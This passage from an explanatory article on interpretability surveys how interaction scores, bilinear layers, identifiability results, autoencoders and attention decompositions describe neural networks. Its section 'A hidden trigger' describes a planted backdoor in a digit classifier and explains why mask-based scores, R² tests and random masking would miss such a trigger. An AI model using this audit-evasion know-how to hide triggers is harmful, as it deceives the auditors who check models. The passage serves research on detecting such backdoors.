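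Instead of testing predictions, researchers can test whether an estimated score equals the score it is meant to estimate. Thies and colleagues did this for ProxySHAP, which also fits trees to masked outputs but calculates interaction scores from the leaves directly. Suppose the masks that reach a leaf of value c keep every feature in a set R and remove every feature in a set L. The leaf then adds

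c · (−1)^|S ∩ L| / ((a + b + 1) · C(a + b, a))

to the Shapley interaction index of any group S whose members all lie on the path to the leaf. Here a and b are the numbers of features in R and L that are not in S. For x₁x₂, only the leaf with both features present has a nonzero value, 1. It gives the pair 1/(1 · 1) = 1 and each feature 1/(2 · 1) = ½, as it should.

For models with up to 25 features, Thies and colleagues calculated exact scores from the model's outputs on all subsets of features, which can require 33 million outputs for one input. They divided the sum of squared errors by the sum of squared exact scores, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than estimating every interaction as zero. ProxySHAP's error was often several orders of magnitude lower than that of other methods. KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better than ProxySHAP on pairs with about 30 features and many queries.

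Most of the larger tests used tree ensembles, because their exact scores are easy to calculate. This could favour ProxySHAP, which also fits trees. But ProxySHAP kept its advantage on transformers, graph networks and artificial functions, so testing on tree models doesn't fully explain that advantage.

These comparisons also show that an approximation can predict outputs well but give poor interaction scores. To save computation, the version of ProxySPEX that Thies and colleagues tested keeps only enough of the trees' Fourier coefficients to cover 95% of their total squared size. The shortened list still predicts the trees' outputs on random masks with an R² of about 0.95. But an interaction score adds up coefficients from many larger sets, so many small omissions can produce a large error. As they raised the cutoff towards 100%, the scores moved closer to ProxySHAP's.

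Comparing an estimate with exact values shows only whether the estimate is accurate. In the exclusive-or example, the Shapley values have no estimation error but an R² of −1. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, Thies and colleagues had 60 to 72 features and no exact values, so they had to go back to R² and removal tests.

### What a high R² leaves open

The main objection to R² is that it measures only how well a summary fits the model's behaviour on masked inputs, under one kind of masking. Randomly masked inputs differ greatly from the input being explained. If each word of a 1,000-word review has an even chance of being kept, about 99.8% of masks keep between 450 and 550 words. Ten thousand test masks will almost certainly include no version of the review with only a few words missing.

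The kind of mask used in the test also affects which method scores best. SPEX learns from masks that keep about half the words, and Kang and colleagues tested with the same kind. Estimated Shapley values are meant to add up to the output on the complete review, and the regression that estimates them gives most weight to subsets that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words. On the longest reviews, Kang and colleagues measured an R² of −17 for these values.

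An explanation can have a near-perfect R² and still be badly wrong about the input it is meant to explain. Suppose each of 20 words adds 1 to a score, and the complete set adds another 20. An explanation that gives each word 1 point is correct on every mask except the complete text, where it predicts 20 and the model returns 40. Because this is only one of 1,048,576 masks, R² is 0.9999. A random sample of 10,000 masks has about a 1% chance of including it. A removal test would catch the error, since deleting any word lowers the score by 21 instead of the predicted 1.

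R² also doesn't measure whether the replacement values were a good choice. For the model x₁ + x₂, whose inputs have a correlation of 0.8, marginal replacement gives an interaction of 0 at (1, 1) and conditional replacement gives −1.6. Each set of Möbius coefficients reproduces its own value function exactly, so both have an R² of 1.

For models that write text, the measured output is even narrower, because Kang and colleagues score only how likely the model is to repeat its original answer when parts of the prompt are missing. The interactions they find can show which sentences support that answer, but not what the model would write instead.

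### A hidden trigger

A test on ordinary inputs can miss much of a change to a model. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a house-number classifier, and its trigger worked 96% of the time. The copies saved before and after the change differed by only 0.09 in their outputs on clean images, compared with 0.62 on images with the trigger. Tensor similarity, which compares symmetric tensors, showed a difference of 0.24, or 0.43 for the digit 9 alone.

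In another experiment, they taught a classifier new digits in stages and later stopped showing it 9s. The tensors for the 9 score then resembled those from the stages before the classifier had learned 9s, so the measure detected a known change in the output where it occurred.

Tensor similarity compares whole models, or their individual outputs, and does not score interactions, so an auditor could not use it to find which pixels form the trigger. The researchers also did not calculate Shapley or Sobol scores for the backdoored model. Such scores are computed from a model's outputs on masked images, so two models that give the same outputs on every masked version of a clean image will have the same scores and the same R². Masking a clean image would add something like a diamond only if the replacement colour were black and the removed patches happened to form a similar shape.

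If the auditor does have an input that contains the trigger, a three-word phrase stays intact in one random mask out of eight, so a method such as SPEX would measure its effect thousands of times. A 20-word phrase stays intact in about one mask in a million, and even 43,008 queries would probably never include the whole phrase.

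## Whether an exact formula shows how the model computes

The weights of a bilinear layer determine its output on every input, including images with a trigger that random masks almost never produce. The interaction matrix therefore describes the layer's function completely. It may still describe the mechanism poorly, because layers that take different internal steps can have the same matrix.

### Recovering the matrix from outputs

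Anyone who has the interaction matrix can calculate the function, and the reverse is also true. Let f(x) = xᵀQx, where Q is symmetric. Multiplying out f(x + y) gives f(x) + f(y) + 2xᵀQy, so

xᵀQy = ½[f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)].

Mathematicians call this step polarisation. If x is 1 for feature i and 0 elsewhere, and y is 1 for feature j and 0 elsewhere, the left side is the matrix entry Qᵢⱼ. The bracket is then the pair's second difference with a baseline of zeros, because f(0) = 0.

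Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues rely on the general version of this result, in which symmetric tensors of order n correspond one to one with polynomials of degree n when the input includes a constant 1. For order three, the bracket becomes the alternating sum that defines a three-feature Möbius coefficient, except that the same feature can appear more than once. If feature 1 appears twice and feature 2 once, computing the sum requires the output at x₁ = 2. The sum is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 for x₁²x₂ and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for x₁x₂, so it distinguishes two functions that on/off masks cannot tell apart.

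The symmetrised weights of a single layer therefore contain the same information as its outputs. For a layer with biases and 512 inputs, one query at zero, two for each feature (at 1 and −1) and one for each pair of features recover every coefficient. A computer could run these 131,841 queries in seconds.

Symmetrising also removes the evidence about which products the layer computes. The first section described one network that multiplies x₁ by x₂ and another that squares their sum and their difference. Written as bilinear layers, both have the same interaction matrix. At the input (3, 3), the single unit of the multiplying layer returns 9. The two units of the squaring layer return 36 and 0, which the output weights of ¼ and −¼ combine into 9. The separate weight matrices W and V show this difference.

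Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that stays the same whether one unit does a job or many units share it, though they acknowledge that philosophers disagree about when two systems count as equal. Their choice suits an auditor who wants to know whether two models will always behave alike, but not someone who wants to know which steps a model takes.

### What the weights add

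Even if queries can recover the matrix, the weights are still needed, partly because the recovery works only if we already know that the function is quadratic. A ReLU network could match a quadratic on all 131,841 queried inputs and still respond differently to a trigger. Inspecting the model rules this out by showing that the layer is bilinear.

The number of coefficients is a second reason. Three bilinear layers with 512 inputs and 512 units each have about 1.6 million weights and biases, but the polynomial they compute can have 1.3 × 10¹⁷ coefficients. Recovering these one by one would take more than four years at a billion queries per second. Some questions about the polynomial are still easy to answer from the weights. For example, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculate the average agreement between two deep networks over Gaussian inputs layer by layer, without listing coefficients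 or sampling inputs.

The weights of a deep network also show its intermediate steps. Suppose one two-layer network computes (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another computes (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). Both return 24 for the input (1, 2, 3, 4), but the first layer produces 2 and 12 in one network and 3 and 8 in the other. Both networks compute the polynomial x₁x₂x₃x₄, so even an exact list of its coefficients doesn't show which pairs a network multiplies first.

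#### Reading three layers together

Looking at each layer's weights separately can be misleading too. Dooms and colleagues trained a network with three bilinear layers on photographs of house numbers, with 256 dimensions between layers. They compared a standard decomposition of each layer with a new method, ODT, that accounts for the whole network. ODT first rewrites each layer so that its output directions are at right angles and have equal length, and moves the remainder into the next layer. Then, for each connection between layers, it calculates how much each direction contributes to the whole network and drops those that contribute least.

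The table shows how many dimensions each method found to be effectively in use:

| Connection | One layer at a time | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Into layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to the digit scores | 229.2 | 5.7 |

A layer can produce many directions that later layers don't use, and a decomposition of that layer alone still counts them. Removing about 70% of the dimensions left accuracy unchanged, which supports the lower counts.

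The rewritten network was also simpler than its maximum degree of eight suggests. In the first two layers, about 90% of the interaction matrices' size came from linear effects, and most of the multiplication of features happened in the third layer. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the third layer's main eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as if the earlier layers were linear, and the resulting images looked like digits.

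This is useful information about the mechanism that the overall polynomial would not provide directly. However, ODT replaces the numbers that pass between layers with weighted sums of those numbers, so it preserves what happens in each layer but not what each original unit does. Its ranking of directions also does not account for which inputs are common, though Dooms and colleagues plan to include the dataset in the calculation.

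### When the function determines the weights

In many cases, a network's function nearly determines its weights. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that apply a linear map, raise each resulting number to a fixed power, and repeat. You can reorder the hidden units of such a network without changing its function. You can also rescale a unit, for example by doubling its input weights and shrinking its output weights to compensate. A network is identifiable if reordering and rescaling are the only weight changes that preserve its function.

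For one hidden layer with n inputs, h units and m outputs, they prove that almost every choice of weights is identifiable if the power r satisfies

r ≥ (2h − min(m, h)) / (min(h, n) − 1).

For squaring units, if the hidden layer is no wider than the input, this condition reduces to having at least two outputs. With a single output, the units must raise their input to at least the third power.

A small example shows why the number of outputs matters. The function x₁² + x₂² also equals ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)², and any other pair of perpendicular directions works as well. This output alone therefore doesn't determine which directions the network squares. But if the same two units also produce a second output, x₁² − x₂², they must square x₁ and x₂. Units that square the sum and difference could not produce it, because it is the product (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), which no weighted sum of their squares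 can equal.

For deep networks, Usevich and colleagues prove a similar result layer by layer. If every pair of successive layers meets a slightly stricter condition, almost every choice of weights has only finitely many real alternatives. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, in several cases, the weights are identifiable exactly when the network does not reduce to a smaller one. The general claim is still a conjecture.

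These theorems weaken the objection that a function never reveals its mechanism. If someone knows the architecture and the exact function, there may be only one set of weights that fits. But "almost every" excludes special cases such as networks with redundant units, and training can produce those. The networks in the theorems of Usevich and colleagues also use powers of single sums, whereas a bilinear unit multiplies two different sums. A bilinear unit is equivalent to two squaring units, because

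(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)²,

so the identity of the original units can disappear even when the squares are unique.

Finding the weights may also be impractical. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes that computing the smallest number of simple terms that add up to a tensor is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Fitting the terms also becomes numerically unstable for high-order tensors.

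### Many explanations of one network

Knowing a network's weights is not enough to determine which higher-level explanation of it is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute exclusive-or. It had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to check possible explanations exhaustively.

They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers after everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. For each circuit, they tried to label every unit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the unit's activations. Each circuit had 536 valid labellings on average, for a total of 45,543.

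Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Exclusive-or can be computed as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test whether a group of units represents an intermediate step such as "either", a researcher replaces the group's activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

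The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Adding a second output to the polynomial networks had a similar effect, since in both cases an explanation has to account for more.

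The experiment found 45,543 ways to describe the exclusive-or network's computation in terms of logic gates, but the network had one set of weights and performed one sequence of arithmetic steps. The tests used only the four combinations of inputs with some added noise, and tests on other inputs might eliminate many of the descriptions. The networks also had only a handful of units and were not bilinear. A larger network for telling 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, so the problem is not limited to logic gates, but nobody has counted explanations in a large language model.

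Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each one lets people predict and control the model. They doubt that choosing the simplest will be enough for anyone who wants a single explanation. An explanation with one more unit might describe entirely different steps, and the extra unit would be a weak reason to reject it.

### A replacement that invents an interaction

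Researchers often replace part of a network with something easier to interpret, which introduces another source of error. A transcoder is a small network that predicts a layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) tests whether a transcoder finds the right steps when the layer's computation is completely known.

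The layer took the absolute value of each input separately, using ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ). On random data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these pairs of units. Olah then repeated one data point, with the first three inputs set to 1 and the rest to 0, so that it made up about 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that detected this point and produced all three outputs at once, because the training rewarded using one active feature instead of three.

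The original layer contains no feature interactions, because each output depends on a single input. The extra feature responds to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ through a ReLU, so the three inputs interact in it. Someone reading the transcoder's weights would find an interaction that came from how often one data point appears, not from the layer.

Olah largely removed the extra feature by also training the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives, which measure how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This suggests that the transcoder's error was partly in the function it computed. Near the repeated point, its output was nearly right but responded wrongly to small changes in the input. Matching derivatives would not distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different steps. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and the layer is far simpler than those in language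 models.

### Choosing the directions

An exact matrix still has to be described in terms of some set of directions. Eigenvectors are a convenient choice, but they are always at right angles, and nothing forces a network to use perpendicular directions. Consider a layer that squares x₁, squares x₁ + x₂, and adds the results:

x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂².

The eigenvectors of the layer's interaction matrix are about (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, −0.85), with eigenvalues of 2.62 and 0.38. Neither eigenvector points in the direction of x₁ or x₁ + x₂. Together with the eigenvalues, they give the right output for every input, but the layer never computes the projections onto them. Changing the units of one input, say from metres to centimetres, would also change the eigenvectors.

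For their digit classifiers, Pearce and colleagues decomposed each digit's score separately. For a single score, infinitely many sets of directions give the same function. Requiring the directions to be at right angles selects one set, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal, but that requirement is a mathematical convention. A joint decomposition of all ten scores could use the fact that they share the same units. The eigenvectors' resemblance to pen strokes is still evidence that they capture something meaningful, but it doesn't show that the classifier's units detect those strokes.

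#### Bilinear autoencoders

Directions learned from activations can be easier to interpret, but they make the explanation depend on data again. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result depends on training choices in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. Their autoencoder learns quadratic features of the activations, zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx, and uses them to reconstruct the products of all pairs of activations. One feature can describe a curved shape, such as a circle, that would require several features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

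The researchers trained these autoencoders on activations from Qwen 3.5, a language model with 800 million parameters. One feature placed uses of the word "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. When they limited how many basic directions each feature could combine, five dimensions were enough to describe most features well.

Autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity shared just 15% to 50% of their features, but the spaces those features covered were more than 90% alike when sparsity levels were similar. The researchers conclude that it may be more useful to ask which decomposition is interpretable than which is true. The differences between autoencoders seriously limit interaction scores, because a score for two features means little if another equally good autoencoder doesn't contain them.

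#### PolySAE and co-occurrence

An autoencoder can also have its own interaction weights. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) point out in *PolySAE* that the decoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder can only add feature directions together. If a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature are both active, it adds their directions whether the text is about Starbucks or merely mentions a star and coffee. PolySAE also has directions for products of two or three features, so "star" and "coffee" together can contribute something that neither contributes alone.

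To check whether these interactions merely reflect how often features appear together, the researchers trained PolySAE on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They calculated the strength of each pair of features' interaction from the decoder's weights, then ran a million web texts through the model and counted how often both features were active on the same word or word fragment. The correlation between strength and count was only 0.06, compared with 0.82 between feature covariance and co-occurrence in an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

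The low correlation shows that the learned weights are not just a table of frequent pairs. It is weaker evidence that they capture meaning, because random weights would also have a correlation near zero with co-occurrence. The comparison figure is unsurprising too, since features that are often active together tend to have a high covariance. The evidence for meaningful combinations comes mainly from selected examples, such as "star" with "coffee" for Starbucks and "surgery" with "transgender" for gender reassignment surgery. Across four language models, PolySAE's individual features also identified properties of a text about 8% better on average, with similar reconstruction error.

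Even if every example is right, the interaction weights are part of the autoencoder, not GPT-2, and describe how to rebuild activations that GPT-2 has already produced. A strong weight for "star" and "coffee" suggests that the activations for Starbucks contain something beyond the sum of the two features, but GPT-2 might have looked up the name as a whole instead of combining the two concepts. Testing this would require intervening in GPT-2's earlier layers.

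#### Preferring short explanations

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a principle for choosing between decompositions. They judge an explanation by its faithfulness and description length, the amount of information needed to write it down. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the right outputs, from compositional faithfulness, which also requires the explanation to reproduce the mechanism.

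The distinction matters for the network that squares the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂. "It multiplies x₁ by x₂" is short and always predicts the right output, so it is behaviourally faithful. An explanation that also matches the internal steps must be longer, because it has to mention the two squares. Choosing the shortest explanation would therefore give the wrong mechanism. The framework makes this trade-off explicit and, for suitable models, measurable. But *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* covers only how to split a model into parts, and leaves describing the parts and validating those descriptions to separate methods.

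### How far exactness reaches

No fixed interaction matrix describes SwiGLU, a common gated layer in language models that passes one of its two linear maps through a smooth curve called Swish. Dropping the curve restores exactness at some cost in performance. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, compared both designs with a new one, SQS, that replaces the curve with another. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better, as it is for loss:

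| Test | Bilinear | SwiGLU | SQS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: loss | 0.143 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| Handwritten digits: accuracy | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Clothing images: loss | 0.567 | 0.361 | 0.389 |
| Clothing images: accuracy | 84.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Children's stories: perplexity | 7.80 | 7.73 | 7.63 |

On digits, the bilinear network was equally accurate but had about twice the loss, so the probabilities it assigned to its answers were worse. The story models differed in perplexity by less than 1%, but they were tiny and wrote barely coherent text, so they are weak evidence about large models.

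SQS had eigenvectors similar to those of a bilinear layer, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 for the most important ones. But its interaction matrix is no longer exact. When the curve's input rises from 1 to 10, its output rises only from 0.66 to 1.67, whereas a bilinear layer would preserve the tenfold increase. The eigenvectors may still be a useful summary, but they don't determine SQS's output on unfamiliar inputs.

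In the house-number experiments of Dooms and colleagues, bilinear networks remained less accurate than matching ReLU networks as depth increased. Their accuracy rose from 83.8% with one layer to 86.5% with four, while the ReLU networks went from 85.7% to 88.0%. For language models, Dooms and colleagues cite a finding by Pearce and colleagues that bilinear transformers learn about 6% less efficiently from data. A developer with plenty of data could make up for that by training slightly longer.

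Normalisation also breaks exactness. Many models divide each list of activations by its overall size to keep the numbers in a stable range. Even a single product x₁x₂ then depends on every other activation, because all of them affect the divisor. Dooms and colleagues avoided this by dividing by an average over many inputs. After training, that average is a constant, which they can absorb into the weights.

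#### Attention scores

One part of an ordinary transformer is already bilinear. An attention head decides how much information to carry from each earlier position by giving every position a score. If x is the list of activations at the current position and y is the list at an earlier one, the score in a standard head is xᵀMy, where M comes from the head's weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write x and y as sums of sparse-autoencoder features. With strengths aᵢ and bⱼ and directions dᵢ and dⱼ, the score becomes

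Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (dᵢᵀMdⱼ),

plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Every term pairs a feature at the current position with one at the earlier position, and together they add up exactly to the score. Since x and y are different inputs, M does not need to be symmetric, and its antisymmetric part affects the result.

The researchers, who work at Anthropic, applied this to the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In the relevant heads, features at the second "Aunt" interacted with features at "Sally" that represent names in general and names of aunts or uncles. To test this explanation, the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where those heads used it to calculate their scores. The model then predicted common names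 for aunts instead of "Sally". The researchers had used the exact formula to identify a possible cause, and the intervention showed that the model's answer depended on it.

The formula explains a score but not the resulting attention. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, so positions compete. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second score rises to 2, each position gets 50%, although nothing in the formula for the first score has changed. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but they still have to search by hand for the ones that matter through this competition. Many models also adjust M according to the distance between positions, which adds information that the features do not contain.

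The features still come from a dataset. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses covariances instead of an autoencoder to find a few interpretable components of the attention scores, but covariances also have to be estimated from data.

Some researchers obtain simple interactions by limiting the explanation to one prompt. Anthropic (2025) builds attribution graphs with the attention shares and normalisation divisors fixed at their values for that prompt, which makes the effects of features on one another linear and easy to add up. A different prompt produces different shares and divisors, and therefore a different graph. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead change the model, replacing softmax with the product of two sets of attention scores. Each attention layer is then a polynomial of degree five, so its formula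 holds for every prompt.
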